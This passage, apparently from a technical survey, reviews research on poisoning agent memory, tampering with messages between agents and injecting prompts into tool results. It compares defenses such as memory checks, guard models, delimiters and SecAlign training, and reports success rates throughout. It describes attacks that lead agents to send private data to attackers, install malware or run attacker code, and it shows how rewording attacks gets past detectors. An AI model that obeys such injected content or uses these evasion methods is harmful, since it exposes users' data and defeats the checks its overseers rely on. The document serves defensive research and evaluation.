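A stored statement can also have the same effect as an instruction. If an assistant has stored the claim that the company sends copies of its proposals to a certain archive address, it will add that address the next time it sends one. The attacker supplied only a claim about how the office works, and the instruction to send came from the user. When an agent uses its memory to decide how to carry out tasks, the difference between planted instructions and false data affects the outcome much less than it affects what a filter detects.

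The descriptive versions worked much less often when the attacker wanted the assistant to exceed its permissions, for instance by sending an email that the user had asked to review first. The assistants then tended to treat the stored text as an optional guideline. A false statement seems to work best when it fills in a detail that the user has left open. An explicit rule from the user therefore gives some protection, even though it doesn't detect the false statement.

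MemMorph, the attack on tool choice, also used statements. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues added a technical fact, an incident report and a policy to a memory of 300 genuine records. The three added records appeared to support one another, and none contained an instruction about which tool to use. The agents retrieved at least one of the three in 92.3% of tasks and chose the risky tool in about 71% on average. The highest rate was 85.9%, for Claude Opus 4.1 on one benchmark.

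For those results, the researchers wrote the records directly into the memory. When they planted the records through conversation with the agent, as in MINJA, the attack's success rate fell by an average of 9.9 percentage points. The rate also fell to 43.1% as the memory grew to 2,000 records, so genuine records weakened the attack but did not stop it. Direct access to a memory is uncommon, but ordinary software flaws can provide it. Forkast describes one in OpenClaw (CVE-2026-25253) that attackers could use to change the agent's instruction file.

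### Rules for what an agent may store

A developer can put a check between the agent's decision to save something and the memory itself. Torres and colleagues built three versions of such a check, called AM-Sentry, in which a language model assesses every candidate memory. The middle version shows why false facts are hard to keep out. The model gives each candidate four scores from 0 to 1: *o* for origin (1 for the user's own words, 0.2 for an email from an untrusted sender), *r* for reliability, *u* for future usefulness, and *t* for type (1 for an instruction, 0.7 for a workflow, 0.1 for contact information, 0 for a fact). The software then calculates

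*U = 0.6u + 0.4r* and *V = t(1 − o)*,

where *U* stands for usefulness and *V* for vulnerability, and it stores the candidate if *U* is above 0.4 and *V* is below 0.6.

The check rejects an instruction from an untrusted sender, which gets *V* = 0.8. It passes a new address for a colleague from the same sender (*V* = 0.08), a plain false fact from any source (*V* = 0) and, narrowly, a false description of a workflow (*V* = 0.56). Only the usefulness score can then keep these out, and a contact detail that the model rates as essential passes that test even with a reliability of zero. With GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini, this version still admitted at least 70% of the descriptive attacks.

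In the strictest version, a model is asked directly whether an entry could change the agent's behavior and whether it contradicts the agent's existing memories. A second model then looks for signs that the attacker's text manipulated the first. This version admitted an average of 15% of descriptive attacks with three of the models, but 77% with Llama 3.1 8B. When the researchers also screened memories as the agent retrieved them, the attacks' average success rate fell below 12% with those three models and to about 20% with Llama.

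With AM-Sentry, the assistants' answers about the simulated week became only slightly less accurate, but each save needs one or two more model calls. The attackers in these tests didn't know about AM-Sentry, and the researchers chose the checklist's weights by intuition, so an attacker who studied the checklist would probably do better.

A simpler rule depends only on where the content came from. Das and colleagues tested four defenses on an assistant that reads and sends email. An attacker's email plants an instruction in the assistant's memory, 100 harmless sessions follow, and the user then mentions something private, such as income or an illness. The attack succeeds if the assistant emails those details to the attacker. An automated search rewrote the attack for each defense and each type of memory, so this test was tougher than the one AM-Sentry faced. The table shows each defense's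 range of results with Gemini 3.1 Pro across the types of memory to which it applied.

| Defense | Attacks that succeeded | What the assistant can no longer do |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80–100% | |
| Store only what the user writes | 5–10% | Reliably recall its own earlier suggestions |
| Store nothing more once a session has read the inbox | 0–5% | Remember anything it learned from email |
| Limit each memory to 80 characters | 20–85% | Keep long entries intact |
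| Block sending once a session has read the inbox or retrieved a memory that came from such a session | 0% | Reply to email without a person stepping in |

The length limit is the weakest defense because an attacker can write a shorter instruction. It made no difference on memory that keeps a plain list of facts. The rule against storing anything from the inbox works well against both orders and statements because it doesn't need to distinguish them. But it also discards a supplier's genuine change of address, so a company that wants its assistant to remember such changes would have to enter them by hand.

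Das and colleagues proved that the last defense stops this kind of theft if the harness tracks every memory's origin correctly. The proof covers only sending, so a false memory could still change an answer that the user reads and acts on. The researchers therefore recommend choosing a defense based on what the assistant has to do. For example, an assistant that never sends anything would lose little under the last defense.

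### Isolation, visibility and repair

Giving each user a separate memory blocks MINJA, which relies on one user being able to poison another's memory. But the agent can then no longer use what it learned from one employee to help the next. Separate memories also don't stop an attack emailed to the victim, because the assistant stores the attacker's claim in the victim's own memory.

Users can make hidden changes easier to notice by asking the agent to report what it did. When Zhang, Zhao and colleagues added such a request to the user's prompt, MemGhost's full success rate fell to 1.8% on OpenClaw with GPT-5.4 and to 23.2% on the Claude Code SDK with Sonnet 4.6. OpenClaw still stored the false memory in 67.9% of cases. The request mostly removed the attack's secrecy, so it helps only if somebody reads the report and deletes the entry, and nobody may be there to do that when the agent checks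 the inbox on a schedule. A log of memory changes written by the harness would be more dependable, because injected instructions can't make the harness omit a change.

*Taming OpenClaw* (2026) proposes restoring a poisoned agent from an earlier checkpoint. This removes the bad entry without anyone having to find it, but it also erases everything useful the agent has learned since then. The defender also has to know roughly when the poisoning happened, which may have been a hundred sessions earlier.

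The memory may not be the only place that needs cleaning. In one *Bad Memory* experiment, Claude Haiku 4.5 copied the code that exposed the private key into a program file in 6 of 10 trials. In a later session, it found that file, took it as an example of the project's conventions, and included the code in all 10 trials. Deleting the original instruction at that point would have left the copy in place.

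Another defense keeps doubtful claims but limits what they can cause. *ZoneClaw* (2026) stores them in a separate zone of memory and doesn't let the agent act on them. The assistant could then tell an employee that an email had announced a new account number for the printing firm, but it couldn't pay into that account based on that claim. This defense doesn't depend on recognizing the attack, and the agent still learns from what it reads. But *ZoneClaw* also documents a task that failed under the defense, at the handoff from the part of the agent that plans to the part that acts.

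## Checking messages from other agents

In many systems, one agent plans and another acts, so anything the planner has read can reach the acting agent in a message. The office assistant also receives messages from the maintenance contractor's agent, and its harness treats them like the employee's own requests.

### How agents divide work

Developers split a task among several agents so that each can have its own instructions and tools. Three arrangements are common:

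- In a hub, a planner divides the task, sends a piece to each worker, reads the results and decides what happens next.
- In a chain, each agent works on what the previous one sent and passes on its own result.
- In a group of peers, every agent reads every message, and one agent or a separate judge draws the conclusion.

The agents may belong to different organizations. *A Survey of LLM-Driven AI Agent Communication* (Kong, Lin and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a traveler's agent that arranges a trip with the agents of hotels and train companies. One standard for such exchanges is the Agent2Agent protocol (A2A), which Google introduced in April 2025 and the Linux Foundation now governs. An agent first reads the other agent's Agent Card, a document that lists its skills, address and login requirements. It then logs in, sends a task and receives the result. A2A is designed to hide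 how the other agent does the work, so the agent that sent the task can't see what the other agent read while doing it.

*Multi-Agent Systems Execute Arbitrary Malicious Code* (Triedman, Jha and Shmatikov, 2025) distinguishes data from metadata in agents' messages. Data is the result of the work, such as the date of a repair. Metadata, such as an error message or a report that a step is complete, describes how the work is going, and a planner uses it to choose the next step. False metadata can therefore change what the agents do even when all the data is correct.

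### Three ways a message can mislead

Suppose the contractor's agent tells the assistant that a replacement fan has arrived and gives an account number for the deposit. If the account belongs to a thief, the message, like a manipulated tool result, has three possible explanations.

| What happened | Does a signature from the contractor's agent expose it? | What else could expose it |
|---|---|---|
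| Someone on the connection changed the number | Yes | A call to the contractor |
| The contractor's agent is malicious and chose the number | No | A supplier record that the agent can't edit |
| The contractor's agent is honest and copied the number from a fraudulent email | No | The same supplier record, or a check on what that agent reads |

To sign a message, the contractor's agent uses a secret key to calculate a code from the exact text. The assistant's harness checks the code with the matching public key, and the check fails if anyone has changed even one digit. But as with sensors and tools, a valid signature doesn't make the content true. If an honest agent copies the number from a fraudulent email into its message, its signature is still valid, and the assistant pays the thief.

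Attackers can also exploit an honest agent without access to the connection between agents. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* points out that the agent that read the malicious content passes it on in its normal messages.

*On Understanding, Identifying, and Mitigating Vulnerabilities in Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) and *Attack the Messages, Not the Agents* (2025) both report that agents' messages often lack signatures. Without them, a compromised agent can write a trusted agent's name in the sender field, as *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (2026) describes. This trick fails if the harness identifies senders by their keys instead of the names they give.

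### Altered messages

*Red-Teaming LLM Multi-Agent Systems via Communication Attacks* (He, Lin and colleagues, 2025) tested what an attacker could do by intercepting the messages to a single agent. In this attack, called Agent-in-the-Middle, the attacker's language model reads those messages and writes instructions to the victim. It then reads the next messages to see how well its instructions worked and revises them. The attacker controls none of the agents and doesn't know how they are connected.

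The agents, built on GPT-4o, answered science questions or wrote programs. The attacker wanted them either to produce a specific wrong output or to refuse the task. The researchers tested both goals on four sets of tasks, four network shapes and two software frameworks, 64 combinations in all. The attack succeeded more than 40% of the time in every combination and more than 70% of the time in 50 of them. The table shows some of the results for AutoGen, one of the two frameworks.

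| Attacker's goal | Chain | Tree | Group of peers | Random links |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change the answer to a biology question | 93.1% | 40.7% | 43.9% | 51.5% |
| Add an unwanted function to a program | 95.2% | 90.4% | 96.3% | 82.6% |
| Make the system refuse a biology question | 96.3% | 93.7% | 94.9% | 89.2% |
| Make the system refuse a programming task | 86.5% | 83.9% | 87.3% | 84.9% |

The chain had the highest rate in 12 of the 16 comparisons, and the group of peers had a slightly higher rate in the other four. The chain had three agents, and the last one had to write the answer from what the victim sent it. In a group, a judge read the whole discussion, and the other agents could object to a wrong answer. The other agents had less reason to object to an extra function that didn't interfere with the program.

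The victim's position in the network mattered as much as the network's shape. When the attacker intercepted messages to the third agent in the group instead of the second, the attack's success rate on biology answers rose from 43.9% to 95.3%. In the tree, where pairs of agents report to a parent, it rose from 40.7% to 67.4% when the victim was a parent. So the low figures for groups and trees are partly due to the choice of a less influential victim.

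He et al. also attacked two systems that imitate software companies. In MetaGPT, whose agents work in a chain, the attack succeeded in 75.7% to 100% of cases, depending on the task and the victim's role. In ChatDev, it never succeeded when the victim was in one of the two senior management roles, but it did in 45.4% to 69.3% of cases when the victim was in one of the two roles that take part in coding. ChatDev specifies the goal and expected output of each phase, which limits what a manipulated message can change, much as typed fields limit what a tool can return.

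None of these systems checked signatures. If they had, the attacker could not have changed or added a message unnoticed. The experiments are better evidence of what happens after an agent accepts a manipulated message than of how often an attacker could deliver one.

### Malicious peers and the A2A protocol

A malicious agent can follow every rule of a protocol and still deceive the agents it works with. *A2ABreak* (Lotfi, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) converts the A2A specification into a formal model with 37 states and 76 transitions, then looks for attacks that break no rule. It finds 11 weaknesses, all of which remain when every optional safeguard, including signed Agent Cards, is on.

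In A2A, agents describe their own skills, and nobody has to verify the description. A signed card proves who published it, but the agent may still be unable or unwilling to do what the card describes. It could accept a confidential task and return an invented result. A2A also doesn't tie a conversation to the client that started it, so a different client with a valid login could add a task to it.

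A2A also checks identity separately on each connection and doesn't pass it along. If a parts dealer's agent gave the account number to the contractor's agent, the assistant would learn only that the contractor's agent had sent it. Lotfi and colleagues reported this flaw and the one in conversations to A2A's maintainers and are working with them on changes. Because these are flaws in a specification, we can't infer from them how often an attack would succeed against a deployed agent.

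An Agent Card needs its own check, as a tool description does, because an agent relies on the card before sending any task. *We Have All the Cards* (November 2026) identifies ten ways to manipulate a card, examines cards already in use, and proposes a check before first contact.

There is still little evidence on attacks between agents. According to *Measuring LLM Agent Defenses by Layer* (2026), researchers began to study A2A's security systematically only this year, and the studies it reviews analyze the specification without demonstrating a complete attack. *Beyond Single-Model Injection* (2026) found no earlier work that systematically lists attacks specific to multi-agent systems and measures their success rates. *An Exploration of Attacks on AI Agent Systems* (2026) tested A2A and group chats between agents, but it used a small Llama 3 model from 2024 and ran each test only three to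 five times.

### Honest agents that pass on an attack

*Prompt Infection* (Lee and Tiwari, 2024), an early study of this problem, tested malicious text that tells each agent to repeat it to the next one, much as a computer virus copies itself. Only the first agent read the infected email, web page or PDF. The tests combined 120 user requests with three kinds of attack, using agents built on GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 Turbo.

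The attack succeeded about 20% less often when each agent saw only part of the earlier conversation than when all agents shared the full history. With partial histories, the attack fails if any agent along the way doesn't repeat the text. Without an instruction to copy it, the text rarely got past the second agent.

Lee and Tiwari also simulated a town in which agents talked in random pairs. When the text also manipulated the model that ranked the agents' memories by importance, it spread from one infected agent to all 10 agents in an average of 4.7 rounds, and to all 50 in a larger town in about 11. Otherwise, the infection died out within a few rounds. The researchers infected the first agent by overwriting its instructions, so the simulation shows how an attack might spread but not how easily an attacker could infect the first agent.

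Putting the sending agent's name in front of each message reduced the attack's success by only 5%. The label identifies the message as coming from another agent, but the receiving model can still follow the message's instructions. Combining the label with other changes to the prompt worked much better against the same handwritten attacks.

An honest agent can also pass on an attack without copying its text. Triedman and colleagues put false status reports on web pages and in files, then asked teams of agents to open them. The agent that read the page reported the supposed problem to the rest of the team, and another agent tried to solve it by running the attacker's code. The researchers call the honest agents confused deputies because these agents make an outsider's request look like a colleague's report.

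In the main web test, the attack succeeded in 45% to 64% of runs on average, depending on the team structure. For individual combinations of model and team structure, the rate ranged from 2% to 100%. Three standard prompt injection texts almost never worked on the same systems. Teams that took turns in a fixed order were vulnerable too, so removing the planner gave no protection. The models were GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 and their smaller versions, so the rates may be out of date.

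Some agents detected malicious code but didn't warn the others. In several runs, the coding agent wrote a warning next to the code, then reported success to the planner, which ordered the coding agent to run it. Such warnings would be harder to lose if the harness sent them to the planner as a separate field.

### Do models obey other agents more readily?

Lupinacci, Pironti and colleagues (2025), in *The Dark Side of LLMs*, gave 18 models access to a computer's command line and tested whether they would install malware. The instruction to install it came from the user, from hidden text in a document, or from another agent that had read the document. The researchers reported that 94.4% of the models were vulnerable when the instruction came from the user, 83.3% when it came from the document, and 100% when it came from the other agent.

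This count overstates how reliably the attacks worked. Each test used six prompts and up to three runs per prompt, and a model was labeled "vulnerable" if the attack succeeded even once. The next table counts the prompts separately.

| Model | Prompts that worked from the user | From a document | From another agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 2 of 6 | 1 of 6 | 5 of 6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 1 of 6 | 1 of 6 | 4 of 6 |
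| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3 of 6 | 0 of 6 | 5 of 6 |
| GPT-4o | 4 of 6 | 3 of 6 | 4 of 6 |
| Llama 4 | 0 of 6 | 0 of 6 | 4 of 6 |
| All 18 models | About 74% | About 58% | About 82% |

On this measure, the difference between users and other agents is small on average but large for the models that resisted users best.

The cause may be the wording and instructions rather than trust in other agents. The prompts from users and documents surrounded the command with suspicious text, such as demands to run it without asking for confirmation, while the other agent sent the command alone. The receiving agent was also told in its system message that other agents would call on it to carry out operations. A fair test would keep the wording and instructions the same and change only the sender.

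The receiving agent's tools also affected whether the attack worked. Lupinacci and colleagues gave three of the models a tool meant only for testing network connections. The attack still worked when it came from the user or a document, but it failed when it came from another agent, because the receiving agent copied only the network address into the tool. With a tool that had broader options, the attack through another agent succeeded on all three models. Messages from other agents are therefore not always the most dangerous route, and a defender can reduce the risk by giving the receiving agent narrow tools.

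### How the network's shape affects spread

To compare how far an attack might spread in a chain and in a hub, suppose each has five agents, and an affected agent has an 80% chance of affecting each agent it writes to. In the chain, the first agent has read a malicious web page. In the hub, one of the four workers has read it, so the attack has to go through the planner to reach the other three.

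| Agent | Chance in the chain | Chance in the hub |
|---|---|---|
| Next agent, or the planner | 80% | 80% |
| Third agent, or second worker | 0.8² = 64% | 0.8² = 64% |
| Fourth agent, or third worker | 0.8³ = 51% | 64% |
| Fifth agent, or fourth worker | 0.8⁴ = 41% | 64% |
| Average number of other agents affected | 2.4 | 2.7 |

The hub spreads the attack further because every worker is at most two messages away from every other, but it also has a better place for a check. If the harness screens messages to the planner and stops nine in ten attacks, the average number of other agents affected falls from 2.7 to about 0.3, whichever worker read the page. A check between the first two agents in the chain works equally well in this example, but does nothing if the third agent reads the page. If the planner itself reads the page, the attack affects 3.2 of the four workers on average, and screening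 their messages to the planner won't prevent that.

These figures count affected agents, whereas He and colleagues measured whether the final output was wrong. A short chain can do worse on their measure because nobody reviews the last agent's answer. Real agents also differ in how readily they pass on what they receive. A group of peers can limit the damage from one bad member only if the others have independent information.

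Some attacks depend on the route a message takes. *Conjunctive Prompt Attacks in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) studies two-part attacks that work only when both parts reach the same compromised agent. How the agents are connected affects how likely this is.

### A check at every handoff

*ChannelGuard*, from July 2026, tests a defense that checks text at six points in a system with a planner, several workers and a final model that combines their answers.

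| Where the check sits | What it blocked in the tests |
|---|---|
| The user's request, before the planner reads it | Most direct attacks with familiar wording |
| The planner's message to a worker | Very little |
| A tool's result, before a worker reads it | All 30 attacks on each of five models |
| Stored memory, before a worker reads it | Most memory attacks on two small open models, but fewer on GPT-5 |
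| A worker's output | Some attacks on subtasks |
| The combined answers, before the final model reads them | Nothing |

At each point, the software compares every sentence with 20 attack phrases, using the same cosine measure as document retrieval. It blocks the text if any sentence scores 0.60 or more. If the highest score is between 0.42 and 0.60, it keeps only the first two sentences. Otherwise, it passes the text unchanged.

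"Borrowed safety" in the title means protection that comes from the model or its cloud provider instead of the developer's own application. The researchers ran 90 tool and memory attacks on each of five models without their own defense. None succeeded against GPT-5, but Microsoft's Azure filter stopped 54 of them. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 resisted all 90 without such a filter. A developer who moves to another model or provider could lose this protection without noticing, because a low attack success rate doesn't show what stopped the attacks.

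The defense worked well against familiar wording in the user's request but hardly at all once the researchers reworded the attack to avoid the listed phrases. The table shows success rates without and with the checks.

| Attack in the user's request | GPT-5 | Qwen3-4B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar wording | 33.3% → 16.7% | 80.0% → 3.3% | 76.7% → 10.0% |
| Reworded | 66.7% → 66.7% | 63.3% → 60.0% | 56.7% → 56.7% |

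Each figure comes from 30 questions, so a rate near 50% could be off by about 18 percentage points in either direction. The improvements on Qwen and Llama are too large to be chance, but the one on GPT-5 could be. Even with zero successes in 30 attempts, the true rate could be as high as about 12%. The checks didn't change the models' accuracy on 30 math problems and rarely blocked harmless requests.

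The evidence on messages between agents is weaker still. One attack changed the subtasks after the planner had written them, but it never succeeded on either open model, even without the checks. Another pushed all the workers toward the same answer. Without the checks, it succeeded in 2 of 30 runs on each model. With them, it succeeded in no runs on Qwen and 2 on Llama. These results can't show whether checking agents' messages prevents harm.

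The researchers tested rewording only in the user's request, but the other checks use the same list of phrases. Agents also reword what they read when they summarize it for one another. An uncompromised agent could therefore accidentally reword a listed phrase in an attack, and the next check might miss the attack.

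## Choosing defenses that screen or mark incoming content

Defenses commonly deal with an attack in the content before the agent acts on it, as ChannelGuard does with its list of attack phrases. Four methods take this approach, and each works only if the attack arrives in a certain place and form.

| Method | What it does | What it assumes about the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Guard model | Classifies content and blocks what it flags | It passes through the check and looks different from honest content |
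| Markers and reminders | Label outside text as data, or repeat the user's request | The harness knows which text came from outside, and the model respects the label |
| Rewriting | Paraphrases content or removes parts of it | It depends on exact wording, or on a part that the task doesn't need |
| Trained separation | Trains the model to rank sources, or to ignore instructions in data | It arrives under a low-authority label and resembles the attacks used in training |

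In their survey of prompt injection, Wang and colleagues collected 41 papers on defenses published up to October 2025. Of these, 25 cover defenses that work on the text or the model, and the other 16 cover defenses that restrict what the agent does.

### Guard models

A guard model gives each piece of content a score, and the harness blocks anything above a threshold. Some guard models are small classifiers, and others are general language models prompted to judge whether a text contains a malicious instruction. A less direct method is to instruct a model to repeat a secret word and ignore the text that follows. If the model fails to repeat the word, it has probably followed an instruction in that text.

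None of this helps if the attack bypasses the check. *Injection-Execution Dissociation* (Leong, 2026) tested six defenses against an attack on stored memory. The attacker had placed fake company policies in a company's document store, with instructions for agents to copy their emails to an outside address. In the first of four sessions, a user asked the agent to look up the company's rules and save them. The next two sessions were harmless, and in the fourth the user asked for a project status email. The attack counted as successful if the agent sent an email to the attacker's address.

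Leong tested nine open models with each defense and with none, running each combination 40 times. The agents saved the instruction in all 2,520 runs, so the defenses differed only in whether the agents later acted on it.

| Defense | Attack success, nine models | Attack success, seven models with repeatable results |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.6% | 99.6% |
| Trimming the user's request to its relevant parts | 88.9% | 100% |
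| Classifier on the user's request | 88.9% | 100% |
| Classifier on retrieved documents | 88.9% | 100% |
| Small language model that judges retrieved documents | 88.9% | 100% |
| Security rules in the system message | 77.8% | 100% |
| Memory Sandbox, which removes the tool for reading stored memories | 11.1% | 0% |

The two defenses on the user's request never received the malicious documents, because the agent fetched those from the store, so a better classifier in the same place would have failed too. The two checks on retrieved documents received the malicious policy in all 360 of their runs but never flagged it. The last column leaves out two models whose results did not recur when Leong retested them later. One of those models accounts for the entire improvement from the security rules, and the other accounts for all of Memory Sandbox's failures.

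The checks on retrieved documents failed because they were weak, not because of where they were placed. Leong had built the classifier from only 60 examples, and the judge model had 1.5 billion parameters. A judge with 7 billion parameters did no better. But Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each flagged the malicious policy in all 50 trials and raised no false alarms on ten harmless policy documents. Leong ran these three judges outside the agent and on only one malicious document, so the result doesn't show how they would handle others.

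Memory Sandbox doesn't screen content, and some agents bypassed it by fetching the original document again through another entry point. On three other models, which Leong ran through Amazon's cloud service, the attack succeeded in 13, 22 and 39 of 40 runs despite the sandbox. In a separate experiment with GPT-5.1, the attack succeeded in 74.7% of runs when the agent couldn't read its memories, but in none when it also couldn't search the document store.

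Leong also tested 29 versions of commercial models without a defense and found that a model could save an attacker's instruction without acting on it. GPT-5.4 saved the instruction in all 40 runs but never acted on it when the user asked only for a draft, because that task gave the agent little reason to send anything. When the user supplied the content and asked the agent to send the email, it included the attacker in all 20 runs. Claude Opus and Sonnet models mostly did not save the instruction, and several saved a warning about it instead.

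### What detectors recognize

Even in the right place, a guard model can catch an attack only if the content contains something it recognizes. *WAInjectBench* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 detectors on attacks against web agents, half of them on text and half on images. The test data included 991 malicious and 2,707 harmless pieces of text, and 2,022 malicious and 948 harmless images. The table shows how often at least one detector of each type flagged the attack.

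| Attack | Text detectors | Image detectors |
|---|---|---|
| Posts containing instructions | 60.7% | 100% |
| Added page elements with explicit instructions | 100% | 84.1% |
| Added page elements without explicit instructions | 0% | Not tested, because the screenshot doesn't change |
| Pop-ups containing instructions | 1.4% | 84.7% |
| Altered product pictures whose captions contain instructions | 40.4% | 28.9% for all altered pictures |
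| Altered product pictures whose captions contain none | 8.3% | Included above |
| Tiny color changes across a page | Not tested | 12.8% |

Text detectors mostly caught explicit instructions, and image detectors mostly caught visible changes to the page. The pop-ups contained instructions, but the surrounding text obscured them. This is a reason to check both text and screenshots when an agent reads both, though neither type of detector caught many attacks that had no explicit instruction and made no visible change.

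Combining detectors also multiplies false alarms. The combined text detectors wrongly flagged 2.48% of harmless comments and issue reports. A page in that set had 6.717 of them on average, so if errors are independent, the chance of a false alarm somewhere on a page is

*1 − (1 − 0.0248)^6.717 = 0.155*.

An agent that stopped at every alarm would abandon about one harmless page in six.

Liu and colleagues trained a text classifier on malicious posts, and it caught 90% of similar posts but none of the other attacks. They also rewrote the posts by hand to remove explicit instructions while keeping the attacker's aim. This lowered the detection rate of PromptArmor, one of the two best text detectors, from 70.2% to 35.7%. PromptArmor ran on GPT-4o, so a newer model might do better.

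A guard can also examine the agent's internal activity instead of the text. Zhu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agent is More Brittle Than You Think*, trained a simple classifier on a model's activations after it had read a tool result. For the open model Qwen3-8B, the classifier caught 97.4% of hijacked runs, with false alarms on 5% of normal ones. The training and test runs came from the same banking tasks and four kinds of attack, so the classifier might do worse on another entry point. The method also requires access to the model's internals, which users of commercial models don't normally have.

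A guard model can screen the text the office assistant receives in emails, web pages, retrieved documents and the contractor's messages, though it can miss attacks there. Screenshots need an image detector, and tool descriptions and notes need their own checks. A guard model has nothing to classify in the temperature sensor's readings.

### Markers and reminders

The simplest marker is a pair of delimiters around outside text, with a line in the system message telling the model to treat everything between them as data. An attacker who knows the closing delimiter can write it into an email and make the text after it appear to come from elsewhere, so some designs change the delimiters unpredictably. Spotlighting, which Hines and colleagues introduced in 2024, can also transform the text itself, for example by putting a special character between all the words. The "sandwich" method reminds the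 model of the user's request by repeating it after the outside text, so that the attacker's text isn't the last thing the model reads.

Zhu and colleagues tested these methods with 576 attacks per model in a simulated bank, where the attacker's instructions arrived in tool results. They counted an attack as successful if the agent called the tool the attacker wanted.

| Defense | Qwen2.5-14B | Qwen3-14B | Mistral-7B |
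|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97.4% | 81.9% | 99.7% |
| Warning in the prompt | 99.7% | 86.3% | 99.7% |
| Spotlighting | 98.8% | 88.7% | 99.7% |
| Sandwich | 99.3% | 83.0% | 99.8% |
| Paraphrasing | 99.8% | 86.8% | 99.7% |
| Keyword filter | 98.4% | 86.5% | 99.8% |
| Language model as judge | 100% | 83.9% | 99.1% |

The largest drop in attack success in the table is half a percentage point, and attacks succeeded slightly more often with most of the defenses. The models tested were small open ones that obeyed almost everything, which gave the markers little chance to help. The setup matters too, because other researchers measured an attack success rate of only 36.4% for an undefended Qwen2.5-7B on the wider benchmark that the bank comes from. The table is good evidence that markers can't protect a model that barely distinguishes sources, but weak evidence about models trained to distinguish them.

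More capable models can respond to reminders, though not reliably. Leong put a label before each recalled memory marking it as unvalidated, and the attack still succeeded in all 50 runs on both GPT-5.1 and GPT-4.1-mini. A rule in the system message against acting on email policies from memory stopped the attack in all 50 runs on GPT-5.1 but had no effect on GPT-4.1-mini. A developer who tested this rule on GPT-5.1 and then deployed it on GPT-4.1-mini would have no protection.

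Small changes to a reminder can matter as much as the choice of model. In *The Framing Gap*, Rahman and Kim (2026) gave agents a made-up secret and asked them to summarize a web page designed to make them leak it. In one set of trials, GPT-4o leaked the secret 31.9% of the time when instructed to protect it and 38.1% of the time when not. A broader rule against passing the secret on in any way reduced the rate to zero in 120 trials. When the rule listed specific behaviors but left out the general clause, the secret leaked in 48.8% of 80 trials.

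Markers work best on emails, web text and retrieved documents, because the harness inserts these and knows where they begin and end. It could also mark the contractor's messages, but currently labels them as the user's. Notes are harder to mark because one note may combine the employee's wishes with a claim from a stranger's email, and the harness can't mark the claim unless it recorded where the claim came from. Tool descriptions are poorly suited to markers, since the model has to follow the descriptions. The harness can mark a whole screenshot as untrusted but can't put delimiters around a sentence inside it. Marking a temperature reading as data makes no difference, because the model would treat it as data anyway.

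### Rewriting the content

Another option is to change the content before the agent reads it. For instance, a second model can paraphrase an email, or the harness can remove anything the task doesn't need. Typed parsing of tool results is a strict version of this, because it keeps only a few fields in a known format.

Paraphrasing can break an attack that depends on an exact string. It is less effective against an instruction in ordinary language, because an accurate paraphrase preserves the instruction. In tests by Zhu and colleagues, paraphrasing didn't noticeably reduce the attack success rate on any of the three models in the table.

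Removing specific content worked better in a small test. Leong built a filter that deletes forwarding instructions from recalled memories, along with any email address that the user's current message doesn't contain. The attack's success rate fell from 100% to 0% on three models, with 40 runs each. But the filter relies on text patterns, and Leong warns that an attacker could disguise an address to get past them. It also applies only to recalled memories, so the agent could still find the address in the document store. In an office assistant, the filter would also delete a colleague's genuine address whenever the employee referred to that colleague only by name.

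Rewriting is therefore most useful where the task needs little of the original, as with structured tool results and logs. It is awkward for emails and documents the agent must read closely, and for tool descriptions, where a paraphrase could change a detail the model needs to call the tool. With images, it can even introduce an attack, since shrinking a picture can reveal hidden instructions. An instruction can also survive when one agent summarizes another's message. Rewriting also can't correct false data, such as a wrong temperature reading, unless the true value is known.

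### Training the model to separate sources

Developers can train a model to take labels on outside text into account, since it might otherwise ignore them. In an instruction hierarchy, the model learns to prioritize system messages over user messages, and user messages over tool results. StruQ, a method from 2024, reserves special delimiters for the instruction and the data, and removes those delimiters from any incoming data. It then trains the model on examples where the data contains an instruction and the correct response ignores it.

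SecAlign (2025) gives the model a pair of responses for each such example. One response, *y₊*, does what the user asked, and the other, *y₋*, obeys the injected instruction. For an input *x*, training increases the gap

*log P(y₊ | x) − log P(y₋ | x)*

compared with the model before training. The model thus learns both what to do and what to avoid.

Rahman and Kim tested SecAlign on an agent built on Llama 3.1 8B, placing the web page in the channel that SecAlign reserves for untrusted data. The model without SecAlign training obeyed a standard injection in 20 of 20 trials, while the model with it never did. SecAlign was much less successful against reworded attacks meant to make the agent leak the secret.

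| Defense | Reworded attacks that leaked the secret |
|---|---|
| None | 21.2% |
| Separate channel for the page, without training | 38.8% |
| SecAlign | 32.5% |

The table shows that neither defense closed the gap. It doesn't show that SecAlign made the agent worse, because identical runs in this study could differ by about 13 percentage points. SecAlign's developers trained it to follow text instructions rather than to guard a secret while using tools, so the study also tested it outside its original purpose.

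Rewording affected a larger model too. GPT-4o never leaked the secret in ten classes of openly worded attack, but it did in 40.0% of trials across eight versions of another attack with the same goal. An attacker who tried three wordings from one group would succeed at least once about 96% of the time. Finding an effective approach was harder. The researchers wrote 13 new ones from scratch, and all of them failed in 130 trials. But once someone publishes a page that works, other attackers can easily adapt it.

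A separate guard model caught attacks that GPT-4o missed. Rahman and Kim asked GPT-4o-mini, a weaker model, whether each page contained an instruction to pass on a secret. It flagged all 80 attack pages, with no false alarms on clean ones. The researchers had told it which behaviors to look for, so this result is close to the best case.

### Training against attacks that change

Most trained defenses learn from a fixed collection of attacks. In *CODEL*, Yang, Ou and colleagues (2026) rewrote 48 attacks from the AgentDojo benchmark so that each fitted into the user's task and took effect some steps later. They kept the goals, positions and target tools the same. The attacks' success rate rose from 6.2% to 20.8% against Meta-SecAlign, a later version of SecAlign. It also rose against two guard models, from 14.6% to 33.3% (PIGuard) and from 8.3% to 54.2% (TSGuard).

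CoDeL, the defense they propose, updates the attacks as it trains the model. In each round, a search program looks for injections that the current model still obeys. It favors those with a long delay

*Λ = t_dev − t_inj*,

where *t_inj* is the step at which the model reads the attack and *t_dev* is the step at which it first departs from the user's task. Training then rewards the model with 2 points for refusing an attack and 1.2 for advancing the user's task. Obeying the attack costs 8 points and wasting a step costs 2.5, so the model can't get the best score by refusing everything.

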